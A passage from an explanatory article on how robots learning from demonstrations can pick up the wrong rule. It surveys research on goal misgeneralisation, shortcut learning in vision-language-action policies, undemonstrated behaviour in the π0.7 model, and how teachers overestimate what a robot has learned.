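In an invented example, the cup can take three paths and the robot can represent two preferences, one for staying near the table and one for avoiding the laptop. Each preference assigns a penalty of 0 to the path that fits it best and 1 to the other two. The teacher demonstrates the third path, which is not the best fit for either preference. With β = 2, her choice has a probability of 0.11 under either preference. With β = 0, meaning she chooses at random, it has a probability of 0.33. Her choice is more likely with β = 0, so the robot can infer that neither preference accounts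 for it. If she had shown the path nearest the table, its probability would have been 0.79 under the table preference with β = 2.

The arm behaved this way in Bobu and colleagues' examples. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, it settled on the right weights with a high β. When a real person demonstrated the same task less exactly, it settled on the same weights with a lower β. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, it spread its belief almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. A robot in that state can stop and ask what the person meant, or disregard the demonstration.

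The warning works only if the demonstration looks poor under every rule the robot can represent. If the person happens to sit beside the laptop, a path that avoids her also avoids the laptop, and the arm will learn, with high confidence, to avoid the laptop. Bobu and colleagues concede that a robot may explain a demonstration fairly well with the features it has and attribute the rest to noise. They expect this to happen more often as the range of rules the robot can represent grows, and they see no remedy except much more human input. The neural networks in most current robots can represent an enormous range of rules, so this kind of warning would probably be less useful for those robots.

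### Skills that serve the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, so its designers can define the goal exactly and give correct feedback on every attempt. Underspecification can occur even then. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters placed it at random, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end.

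An overall success rate can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training with 100,000 levels, and the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. Without the baseline agent's rate of 55.50 per cent for comparison, that would look like a partial success. A player that ignores the coin will often run into it on the way, and *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent may owe its small advantage to being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

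In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept heading for that corner after the cheese had moved. In a third experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that could appear anywhere, so it could not rely on position. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things, which they had not needed to decide in order to train it.

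Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, added the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task. In one of their examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. In training, it had a partner that always visited them in the right order, and it learned to follow. When the experimenters replaced the partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It moved skilfully around the obstacles but kept losing points at the spheres, although it could observe its losses. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. Under their definition, this is not goal misgeneralization, because the agent could no longer do the task. The stuck agent lost fewer points than the one following the wrong partner, since an agent that does nothing usually scores about zero.

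Another example from Shah and colleagues involves no reward training and is closer to teaching by demonstration. They gave a large language model ten worked examples of evaluating sums such as j + o − 6. In each, the computer asked the user for the values of two unknown letters before answering. The model then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. The ten examples fit "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something before answering" equally well.

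Both groups define goals by behaviour, so they do not claim that the agent represents a goal internally. The same behaviour can fit several goals. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues ran further tests before concluding that it was simply moving right.

### Shortcuts in current robot policies

The light on the dashboard and the right-hand end of the level are shortcuts, cues that predict the right action in the training data but not in general. Large robot policies learn shortcuts too. For *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), Xing, Luo and colleagues tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings contributed by many projects. In a simulated scene, they told each policy to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a can of Coke, a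 task that appears only in a different part of the collection.

The researchers then produced the effect deliberately on a real arm. They further trained π0, an earlier relative of the π0.7 model, on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from camera position A and demonstrations of another filmed from position B. When they gave it the second instruction with the camera at position A, it tended to carry out the first. Its success rate in such swapped cases was 20 per cent. The camera position had predicted the task perfectly in training, so the policy could choose the right task there without using the instruction.

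Much of the recent evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 130 tasks and 50 human demonstrations of each. Many models complete well over 90 per cent of its standard tests, but the test scenes hardly differ from the training scenes, and *APT* (2026) describes the benchmark as testing performance within the training distribution rather than generalisation. *LIBERO-PRO* changes one thing at a time. When it swapped the positions of objects, the success rates of two well-known models, OpenVLA and π0, fell from over 90 per cent to zero. The newer π0.5 succeeded 8 to 38 per cent of the time, depending on the group of tasks. When the experimenters put a can of alphabet soup where the salad dressing used to be and still asked for the dressing, the robot picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" left its movements almost unchanged.

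In *RageVLA* (2026), a preprint from a robotics company, Singh and Kanjilal moved the target object by measured distances and ran the policy π0.5 in 200 trials at each distance. It succeeded every time with the object in its usual place, in about 60 per cent of trials after a shift of 14 cm, and in about 10 per cent after 28 cm. It failed every trial at 35 cm. Half of those were impossible for any policy, because the object was out of reach or part of the scene was missing, but π0.5 also failed the half that were possible. A teacher who tested it only with the object within a few centimetres of its demonstrated position would have seen nothing wrong.

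Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven aspects of the same tasks without changing the goal. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of four of their ten models before any change and after five of the changes.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Objects moved or added | Instruction reworded | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
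| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 |

A low figure here does not prove that a policy learned a shortcut. A robot that has correctly learned to pick up the soup can still misjudge the soup's position from a new camera angle. To identify the rule, a researcher has to look at what the robot does when it fails, or change an input that only one candidate rule depends on.

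Fei and colleagues tested whether OpenVLA-OFT coped well with reworded instructions because it understood them. When they deleted the instruction altogether, its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, tomato sauce in place of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to fetch the original object. If a scene always came with the same request in training, "do what people do in this scene" fits the demonstrations as well as "do what the instruction asks".

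*LIBERO-PRO* has a similar test with a changed task, but its results are less reliable. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's usual software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. A policy could therefore receive the old instruction, follow it, and be scored as failing. They could not establish which published scores this affects. They cite an independent rerun, posted in an online discussion and not peer-reviewed, in which π0.5 reached 26 per cent with the right instruction, against 1 per cent on the public leaderboard. The results for moved objects do not have this problem, because the instruction is not meant to change in those tests.

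Newer models do better on the milder changes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that completed 96.75 per cent of standard LIBERO trials and, without further training, 80.03 per cent of the 10,030 variants in *LIBERO-Plus*. The best of the original models in Fei and colleagues' comparison had reached 69.6 per cent. A model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeded in 66.0 per cent of trials when the arm started in a different position, compared with an earlier best of 46.2 per cent. All these results come from simulation, and most of the variants alter one thing at a time. Fei and colleagues found that two changes together reduced performance more than their separate effects would predict.

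### Whether the favoured rule is the teacher's

Most of the 64 policies in the opening count will probably never occur. Many are patchworks, such as "take the red cup, except when the lamp is on and there is no spoon", and learning algorithms tend to favour simpler functions. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained made the same choice in repeated training runs, which random selection would not produce. In Sena and Howard's maze, the model's built-in assumptions also happened to suit the task.

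Favouring simple rules helps the teacher only if her rule is the simplest one that fits, and which rule is simplest depends on the network and its inputs. For a robot arm, "take the left cup" may be the easier rule because it needs roughly the same movement every time and does not require the robot to recognise colour. Langosco and colleagues expect that substitute goals will often be easier to learn than intended ones, because the substitutes depend on simpler features or offer more frequent signs of progress. Xing and colleagues propose a similar explanation for robots that follow the camera position. Moving the camera changes the whole image, while two instructions may differ by only a word or two, and networks tend to learn the larger difference first. An algorithm can exclude nearly all the patchworks and still choose wrongly between the two rules that a person would think of.

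A teacher who has learned one robot's preferences may be wrong about another robot that had the same lessons. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze with the yellow line and tested them in over 10 million runs. The agents appeared to prefer colour because they detected the goal through one particular colour channel of the image, and the choice of channel was arbitrary. Changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance events in training, could reverse the preference.

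The experiments show that the rule an algorithm favors often agrees with the teacher's rule in situations close to the demonstrations, but may not when two cues that appeared together in the demonstrations no longer do. They cannot show how often robots learn the wrong rule in ordinary teaching, because Langosco and colleagues fixed the coin at the right on purpose, and *LIBERO-PRO* makes changes that its designers expected to be revealing. A teacher who moves her cups around without thinking about it may never create the problem.

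### What broader data removes

Moving the cups around is the obvious remedy, and there is good evidence for it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. But 2 per cent of a training set as large as the one in *CoinRun* would be 2,000 levels, far more than one person could demonstrate on a robot.

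Xing and colleagues added recordings of a third object, filmed from both camera positions, to the two tasks that π0 had confused. Success in the swapped cases rose from 20 to 75 per cent, and the policy stopped doing the wrong task. Artificially generating the view from the other camera position, without new recordings, raised success to 55 per cent.

They also explain why the third object helped. Suppose the data come in two batches that have no tasks and no camera positions in common. The strength of the link between task and camera position is then

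Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

The link is 1 if the camera position completely identifies the task and 0 if the two are unrelated. C measures the variety of tasks and camera positions within each batch, in bits, and adds it up across the batches. Two equally likely options count as one bit, and four count as two. With one task and one camera position in each batch, C is 0 and the link is 1. With two of each, C is 4 and the link falls to 0.5. With four of each, the link is 0.33. More variety within the batches weakens the shortcut but never removes it while the batches have nothing in common, and the third object gave them something in common.

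Varying the demonstrations can strengthen a shortcut if the variation matches the task. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. One model's success rate on new combinations of task and camera position fell to zero, because each position now identified a single task. A teacher could easily create the same problem by demonstrating each task in a different room.

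Broader data also protects only against the cues that it varies. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 varied recordings, and its overall success rate on *LIBERO-Plus* rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. The rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent when the arm started in a different position. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) generated 132,610 recordings with objects and furniture in new places, and used them to train a small policy that also receives an explicit list of object positions. When objects swapped places, the policy succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 21 per cent for π0.5. But the recordings did not vary the colours or textures of objects, and on one group of tasks with altered objects the policy succeeded in 45 per cent of trials, compared with 92 per cent for π0.5.

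Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the position list, but they checked which rule the policy had learned. They shuffled the objects' positions in the list given to the policy, while leaving every object in its original place and the camera images unchanged. Success fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent, whereas a policy that was replaying remembered movements would have been unaffected.

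Broad earlier training does not make up for a narrow set of examples from the teacher. The π0 model had already learned from large robot datasets when Xing and colleagues taught it to follow the camera position with two narrow sets of recordings. In the cup example, one demonstration with the red cup on the right would rule out "take the left cup". The teacher will give that demonstration only if she happens to move the cup or suspects that the robot has learned the wrong rule. She has little reason to suspect this, because every trial she has watched so far has ended with the robot holding the red cup.

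## Undemonstrated behaviour in large robot models

Large robot models also do useful things that nobody showed them. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model could put a sweet potato into an air fryer, although the company had not deliberately recorded a robot doing this. This result is hard to interpret because nobody could watch all of the model's training data.

An undemonstrated behaviour can be a new skill, meaning a movement that appears in no recording. It can be a new combination, meaning that the recordings contain all the movements but never in that order, with that object or on that robot. It can also be an error, such as closing the hand on air. Most of the published evidence concerns new combinations, although people who hear that a robot did something untaught may imagine a new skill.

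### What π0.7 can draw on

The model's demonstrations come from laboratories, mock homes and real homes. The recordings of earlier models include runs by specialist models that Physical Intelligence had improved through reinforcement learning, and runs in which a person took over partway.

A prompt names the overall task and the current step, such as opening the fridge door. A person can supply the steps one at a time, which Ai and colleagues call coaching, or a second network can generate them. The prompt may also include pictures of what the robot's cameras should show once the step is done. An image generator with 14 billion parameters draws new pictures at the start of each step, and again every four seconds if the step takes longer. It had learned from web images before Ai and colleagues trained it further, partly on robot recordings and first-person human video. Its pictures can therefore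 give the robot information about air fryers even if no robot recording shows an air fryer.

### Tasks that nobody set out to record

Ai and colleagues tested several short tasks for which they had collected no robot data. The robot pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, wiped headphones with a cloth, and spun a desk fan and a set of toy gears. They reported success rates of 60 to 80 per cent for unseen tasks and for familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them. For tasks in the training data, the rate is often above 90 per cent.

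These tasks closely resemble others that Ai and colleagues do not count as new, in which the same model scoops coffee beans into a grinder, wipes a window dry and takes the lid off a peanut butter jar. Scooping rice is probably a new combination of a familiar movement and an unfamiliar food.

The robot needed help with longer tasks, such as loading an air fryer, which earned one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. According to Ai and colleagues, simply asking the robot to do an unseen task of this length would not work. An article on BusinessGhana calls the robot's uncoached attempt passable, while The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* calls it a failure. Both descriptions could fit a robot that opened the fryer, lifted the potato and got no further.

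With coaching, π0.7 did much better than its predecessors. But the coach told the robot the order of the steps, so it didn't have to work that out. Ai and colleagues then trained a network on the coaching sessions to give the instructions instead, and the robot did about as well as it had with a human coach. People had already demonstrated the order in words during those sessions, so only the movements were still undemonstrated.

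The result also depended heavily on how the task was worded. Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, says in the BusinessGhana article that an early air-fryer experiment succeeded 5 per cent of the time, and that the rate rose to 95 per cent after about half an hour of work on how to explain the task. The article doesn't give the number of trials, so the exact figures may not be reliable. A teacher who had watched only the early attempts would have concluded that the robot couldn't do the task, although it could when the task was explained differently.

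In some tests, the robot had to do the opposite of what the data showed. Physical Intelligence had recordings of robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave, but none of the reverse. A policy that had learned the shortcut "do what people do in this scene" would fail at the reverse task, and earlier models did struggle with it. π0.7 could do it, but only with the generated pictures in its prompt. In a second reversed task, the robot had to put the dishes in the rubbish and the rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes. Better obedience to unfamiliar instructions is usually welcome, but it also means that a robot can throw away dishes because an instruction was badly worded.

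Ai and colleagues also had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and heavier than the arms that had supplied most of its folding data. They had collected no examples of laundry folding on the UR5e. The robot succeeded in 80 per cent of trials. Ten experienced operators, who controlled the same arms remotely and had never folded a shirt with them, succeeded in 80.6 per cent. The operators made only 30 attempts in total, so the true rates could easily differ by ten points.

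The UR5e gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the smaller robot had often tilted its hand. Ai and colleagues call this an emergent strategy suited to the larger arms. The vertical grip was unusual for folding, but it may have been common in the company's recordings of UR5e arms doing other tasks, such as putting a pouch into a backpack. If so, the model combined a familiar grip with a familiar task.

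### Proving that a behaviour was never demonstrated

Ai and colleagues call a task unseen if they did not deliberately collect data for it. They also left recordings of earlier models' generalisation tests out of the training data, because π0.7 might otherwise have trained on those models' attempts at the same test.

They concede that this does not establish absence, since a related skill may be in the data under a different label or as an incidental part of another task. For the air fryer, their paper mentions only that similar appliances appeared in human video and in datasets from outside the company. The paper gives no count, but the BusinessGhana article reports that the researchers found two relevant recordings when they investigated. In one, a different robot pushed an air fryer closed. In the other, from a public dataset, another robot put a plastic bottle inside one. Together, the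 recordings cover two of the four steps, one of them with the wrong object. "It's very hard to track down where the knowledge is coming from," Shi says.

Searching the labels for a behaviour will miss any recording that shows it but whose label describes something else. Watching a random sample is not much better. Suppose a researcher watches 10,000 recordings from a hypothetical collection of a million. If she never sees the behaviour, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 300 recordings contain it. If only two do, as with the air fryer, she has about a 2 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them.

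A stronger method is to remove data and train the model again. Ai and colleagues did this on a large scale, removing the 20 per cent of their robot data with the greatest variety of tasks. The retrained model did much worse on some of the unseen short tasks, while a model trained without a random 20 per cent did not decline in the same way. Performance on those tasks therefore depended on varied data, but the experiment does not show which recordings mattered. Ai and colleagues do not report training the model without the two air-fryer recordings, which would test whether they were necessary. Even then, the model would still have recordings of ovens, drawers and microwaves.

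Ai and colleagues argue that the distinction makes little practical difference. If the robot can remix old skills on request, nobody has to collect data for each new task, whether or not the result counts as truly new. That is reasonable for someone who only wants the potato cooked, but the distinction matters more to someone trying to predict the robot's behaviour. If she knows the robot's skills, she can at least consider how they might combine, but she has no such starting point for a movement that appears nowhere in the data.

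Knowing the parts does not seem to be enough for the developers to predict what a model will do either. Ashwin Balakrishna, another of the company's researchers, says in the same article that he could usually guess what a model would do if he knew its data well, and that he had been genuinely surprised for the first time in recent months. He had bought a gear set at random and asked the robot to turn a gear, and it did. This is the recollection of an employee whose company has a product to promote, and there is no written forecast to compare it with. Still, few people could be better placed to predict the model's behaviour from its training data.

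### Skills that only people had shown

Training two policies that differ only in one added data source is a cleaner way to establish that a robot's own data did not supply a behaviour. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) did this with π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They chose four tasks set in situations that their robot data did not cover, and filmed people doing three of them for three hours each and the fourth for five hours. They trained one policy on robot recordings of the most similar tasks, and another on an equal mixture of those recordings and the human video.

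The people wore a camera on the head and, in most of the experiments, one on each wrist. Software reconstructed the positions of their hands, and the training procedure treated the palm and two of the fingers as another robot's hand. The procedure did not estimate how far a person's hand was open, so the policy had to learn from robot data when to close its gripper. By design, every success with human video therefore also depended on robot data.

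| Task | What only the human video showed | Without human video | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put spice bottles on a rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Pack eggs into two cartons | Sorting the eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give the share of trials in which the robot finished the whole job. The third gives the share of objects it put in the right place, and the fourth how accurately it sorted the eggs. Kareer and colleagues say the score nearly doubled over the whole set of tasks. They ran 20 to 40 trials per experiment, so each result is imprecise. With 20 trials for each policy, the dresser result would be 5 successes against 10, a difference that could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the improvement on the spice rack.

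The egg task provides the clearest evidence that a behaviour was missing. There were six white and six brown eggs, so a robot that ignored colour would sort about half of them correctly. The policy trained without human video did little better than that. It could pick up and place eggs but had not learned to sort them. In the 2026 version of the paper, Kareer and colleagues add a toolbox task, in which the robot puts tools into two compartments and latches the lids. They say that the robot data contained the individual movements, but that these were combined in this way only in the human video. Adding the video raised the score by 59 percentage points.

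Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same human video from six starting points, ranging from a network with no robot training to one trained on the full π0.5 mixture. When the earlier training had none or only a quarter of the full variety of scenes and tasks, adding the video brought no benefit. On the dresser task it brought none even at half the variety, and may have done harm. At three quarters and above the gains were substantial, and they were largest when the earlier training also included other kinds of robot. On the egg task, more varied robot training eventually stopped helping the policy trained without video, but it continued to help the policy trained with it.

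Kareer and colleagues describe this as an ability that emerges past a critical level of diversity. Part of the apparent jump may come from the scoring. In the spice task, the robot gets a point only if all three bottles reach the rack. If it places each bottle correctly 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets the point in 22 per cent of trials. At 80 per cent per bottle, that rises to 51 per cent. A steady improvement in skill would then look sudden in the score. However, this can't explain the egg result, because the robot scored a point for each egg it put in the right carton.

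The developers seem to have suspected that human video would become useful at some scale, without knowing that so little special preparation would be enough. In a company post, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), Physical Intelligence writes that the simple recipe worked "to our surprise". But the paper presents the effect of scale as a hypothesis, borrowed from experience with language models, that the developers set out to test.

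A teacher could therefore show two robots the same video of herself sorting eggs, and one might learn to sort them while the other kept placing them at random.

### Unfamiliar robot bodies

It is easier to check that a robot is missing from a training dataset than to check that a task is. A public dataset may contain millions of movements, but they come from a few dozen types of robot, so someone can compare a new robot with the list. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on public recordings and ran it, without further training, on single-arm robots that did not appear in those recordings.

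Zha and colleagues' method, Language-Action Pre-training, describes movements in words. Most vision-language-action models learn to predict joint or hand commands as numbers or arbitrary symbols, which have no counterpart in the text that the underlying network learned from. Language-Action Pre-training instead adds up the hand's movement over a short stretch of a recording and uses a fixed template to convert it into a phrase such as "move left 5 cm", so nobody has to write the descriptions. The large network learns to predict these phrases, and a smaller one attached to it produces the actual commands 25 times a second. Such a phrase means much the same for a long arm as for a short one, though the two arms may need completely different joint angles to make the movement.

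The model succeeded in just over half of its trials on average across the new robots and tasks, about twice the rate of the best earlier models. Zha and colleagues built it to differ from π0.5 only in what the large network learns to predict, so they have good reason to credit the phrases for the improvement.

Here, the robot's body was new. The robots were all single arms, like many in the training data, and other robots may well have done similar tasks. Zha and colleagues note that existing models often fail after a change as small as a different gripper or a wrist camera in another position, so a robot that looks familiar to its owner can be unfamiliar to the model. Their test went further than the shirt-folding test in one respect, because their model had no recordings of the new robots, whereas π0.7 had trained on other tasks with the UR5e. The method was designed for transfer to new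 robots, and Zha and colleagues do not present it as a surprise.

### Retries that may not have been new

The claim that the behaviour was not demonstrated is weakest in *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a post by an engineering student at the University of Toronto. The post is the team's own account of the six weeks that the student and a research lead spent training a humanoid policy for the BEHAVIOR-1K Challenge, a competition in simulated household tasks. Their final score was 1.78 per cent.

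After training on 22 tasks, the policy began to recover from mistakes. If the robot missed an object, it backed up, changed position and tried again, and if it hit a door frame, it approached the door from a different angle. The student writes that no training demonstration contained this behaviour, and that the team had not predicted it, noticing it only while watching test runs.

The post does not say whether the team searched the thousands of demonstrations for this behaviour. A person steering a robot by remote control will sometimes miss an object and try again, and the recording will then contain a retry. The policy may not have needed recorded retries, though. After a missed grasp, the hand is empty and near the object, much as it is just before a successful grasp in every demonstration. A policy that reacts only to the present situation would then repeat the approach, and an observer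 would see a second attempt. Backing away is harder to explain, but the robot may have done this in the demonstrations for other reasons, such as leaving a cupboard. The behaviour was certainly new to the team, but that does not show that it was absent from the demonstrations.

### Undemonstrated errors

An early version of the team's policy predicted held-out demonstrations very accurately, but in use it mostly trembled on the spot, with an occasional violent jerk. According to the student, the policy had learned to continue whatever movement the joints were already making, so it could not start one. Other researchers had found that driving programs also copied their previous action. The team reduced this copying by hiding the joint readings for much of the training, 60 per cent of the time at first, so that the policy had to rely on the cameras.

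Another error was making good movements at the wrong moment. The policy originally made a new plan at every step and averaged it with its recent plans. Partway through an open doorway, the robot sometimes tried to open the door again and collided with it. It would also carry a box to the garage and leave without putting it down. When the team had the policy carry out 50 actions before planning again, its success at moving around rose from about 30 to 100 per cent. The student attributes the original problem to the policy not tracking where the robot was in its task. That fits the behaviour, but the team did not test the explanation separately, and a policy with such a low score may make mistakes that better ones don't.

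A teacher would have no reason to demonstrate trembling, so that movement was probably new. The robot had presumably learned to open doors from its demonstrations, and its error was to do so in a doorway that was already open. Someone who had watched every recording might therefore recognise each movement the robot made and still not expect the collision.

Kareer and colleagues found similar errors when they trained only half of their system on human video of the new kitchen, and the robot got stuck there whichever half they trained. In a π0.5 policy, one part chooses the next step and another moves the arms. When only the first part had learned from the video, it produced sensible instructions that the second part carried out incorrectly. Told to pick up the spice bottle, the robot sometimes picked up one that was already on the tray. When only the second part had learned from the video,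 the first part kept outputting the instruction to pick up a bottle long after the robot had done so.

Even when π0.7 makes an error, such as crumpling a shirt, it may be copying an operator's failed run from the training data. Ai and colleagues trained eight versions on laundry data, using anything from the best 30 per cent of the recordings to all of them. As they added worse recordings, the model kept improving if the data was labelled for speed and quality, but could get worse if it wasn't.

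Ai and colleagues say little about what π0.7 did in its unsuccessful trials, and their scoring rules seldom record it. In the table-setting task, the robot can lose a point for seriously misplacing an item, but most of the rules only award points for completed steps. In the French press task, the robot gets one point if the plunger reaches the bottom and zero otherwise, whether it never moved or knocked the press off the counter.

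## How teachers form beliefs about what the robot has learned

A teacher usually judges what the robot can do after watching a few trials. Suppose she has seen it pick three plants from the front row of the tray without a mistake. To form a belief about the whole tray, she has to estimate how reliable the robot is in situations like those three picks and decide which other situations are like them.

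A simple model, which treats a teacher's expectations as trials she has already watched, shows how much they affect her first judgement. An optimist starts as if she had seen 8 successes in 10 trials, so after three more successes she counts 11 in 13 and expects the robot to succeed 85 per cent of the time. A sceptic starts as if she had seen 2 successes in 10, so after the same three successes she counts 5 in 13 and expects 38 per cent. In Sena and Howard's notation, R̃ = ω(r, Q), r is the three real trials, Q is the ten imaginary ones, and ω adds them up. After 100 successes in a row the two teachers would nearly agree, at 98 and 93 per cent, but few teachers have time to watch that many trials.

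More trials don't help with the second judgement if they all come from the front row. A teacher who thinks position makes no difference will apply her 85 per cent to the back row as well. The teacher with the two cups made the same mistake about left and right.

People may have to judge how well a robot running a large pretrained model will do a task they have never watched it try. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 101 people how confident they were that a robot would complete various kitchen tasks, and then showed them a video of each attempt. Participants who were given an estimated success rate predicted the outcome correctly 61.9 per cent of the time. The robots' average success rate was about 66 per cent, so always predicting success would probably have been slightly more accurate. The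 comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers counted neutral answers as predictions of failure.

### What people read into a learner's behaviour

Most teachers have more experience teaching people than robots, and they tend to explain a robot's behaviour as they would a person's. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied these explanations in *Can You See How I Learn?* by showing people videos of programs that learned by trial and error. The viewers imagined themselves as teachers but could not intervene, so their expectations did not influence what the programs did.

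In the first of two studies, nine people watched a small character learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through the ice. Their remarks about its learning were mainly about how it made decisions (50 remarks), what it knew (36), what it wanted (23) and how it learned (18). One inference was that the character wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although the reward did not include safety.

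In the first study, the interviewer asked what was going on in the character's "brain", which invites people to describe it in human terms. Hilpert and colleagues dropped that wording for the second study, which had 34 participants. They also replaced the character with a cleaning robot that had to avoid breaking vases and a robot arm that pushed a box of medicine towards a patient. The viewers still described the robots in human terms. One said of the cleaning robot that "it has learned what furniture is", and another said that it had divided the room into four quadrants. Only 8 of 1,105 statements explicitly mentioned a machine-learning mechanism. The new questions may also have encouraged human-like descriptions, since they asked directly what goals and knowledge the robot had, although some viewers replied that it had none.

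The cleaning robot learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a number for each combination of situation and move and adjusts these numbers as the robot moves. The robot learned that certain moves from certain squares turn out badly, but nothing in the method represents furniture. If someone moved a vase, the robot would presumably drive into it until it had adjusted its numbers, whereas a person who knew what furniture was would go round it. An explanation can therefore fit all the videos and still wrongly predict what the robot will do in a rearranged room.

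The same viewers were reasonably good at judging progress. After each video, they estimated what percentage of the task the robot had learned. Their estimates rose steadily, and they noticed that the cleaning robot was ahead at first and the arm was ahead later, which matched the rewards the two robots had earned. But a single percentage does not show where a robot will fail, and the study did not ask anyone to predict what the robot would do in a new room.

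### Features the teacher takes for granted

A teacher also tends to assume that the robot notices what she notices. In Ramaraj's example, a robot is learning to build a tower of blocks from spoken instructions. The teacher tells it, correctly, that a blue block is on a green block, and the robot answers, "I don't see it." It has learned only the terms "small block" and "medium block" and does not understand colour words. The teacher may conclude that its camera is faulty or that something is blocking its view.

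In a study with a robot of this kind, Ramaraj found that people explained a failure significantly better when it involved only everyday terms than when it involved terms only the robot used. A teacher who gives demonstrations has less information than these participants had, because she can't tell from a missed grasp which words or features the robot lacks.

### How a wrong assumption becomes an overestimate

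Huang and colleagues used simulated teachers to test how such assumptions affect a teacher's estimate. The teachers are given the exact rule by which the sorting robot updates its belief after each demonstration, but not its initial belief or which features it has. In one condition, the robot starts with a strong preference for a wrong rule. In another, it lacks one of the three features. In a third, it learns a separate rule for each bin, so nothing it learns about one bin carries over to the others. In the second and third conditions, the robot can never learn the task.

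This example uses invented numbers and the two sorting rules from earlier, by colour and by shape. Each demonstration that fits only the colour rule multiplies the odds of that rule by about 7.4. The teacher assumes the robot started undecided, but it initially gave the colour rule a probability of only 1 per cent.

| Demonstrations | Robot's belief in the colour rule, as the teacher estimates it | Robot's actual belief |
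|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 88% | 7% |
| 2 | 98% | 36% |
| 3 | Over 99% | 80% |

After two demonstrations the teacher would reasonably stop, although the robot still assigns a higher probability to the shape rule than to the colour rule. Her estimate of what the robot has learned depends only on what she has demonstrated, so it rises whether or not the robot learns. If the robot had no colour feature, her estimate would rise just as much while the probability the robot assigns to the colour rule stayed at zero. The simulated teachers who got no feedback overestimated the robot in the same way.

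Huang and colleagues tested feedback in which the robot predicts which bin the teacher will put an object in. When she picks up the object, the robot indicates that bin, and moves faster the more confident it is. Suppose the teacher in the example picks up a third object whose colour matches one bin and whose shape matches another. The robot indicates the bin with the matching shape, at 55 per cent of its top speed. She expected it to choose by colour, so she learns that her estimate was wrong.

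With this feedback, most of the simulated teachers' estimates became accurate. The best teachers considered several possible explanations for the robot's guesses, such as a missing feature, and soon estimated its performance almost perfectly. However, Huang and colleagues had included the true explanation among those the simulated teachers considered, and a real teacher may never think of it. Feedback led to better learning only when the robot had started with a wrong preference. When the robot could not learn the task, feedback helped the teacher find this out.

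### Measuring the belief directly

Huang and colleagues then ran an online experiment in which 87 people taught a virtual robot to sort objects into three bins. The objects lay in two rings around the bins. Those in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. The participants had to teach both rules with as few examples as possible. Everyone taught first without feedback and then with it.

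Afterwards the participants rated how far they agreed that the robot had learned each rule. Huang and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and used them to calculate the mental model discrepancy:

discrepancy = teacher's rating of the robot's understanding − robot's measured performance

Performance here is the average probability the robot assigns to the correct bin across the objects the rule covers. A teacher who gives a rating of 0.9 when performance is 0.5 has a discrepancy of 0.4, an overestimate. A negative discrepancy is an underestimate.

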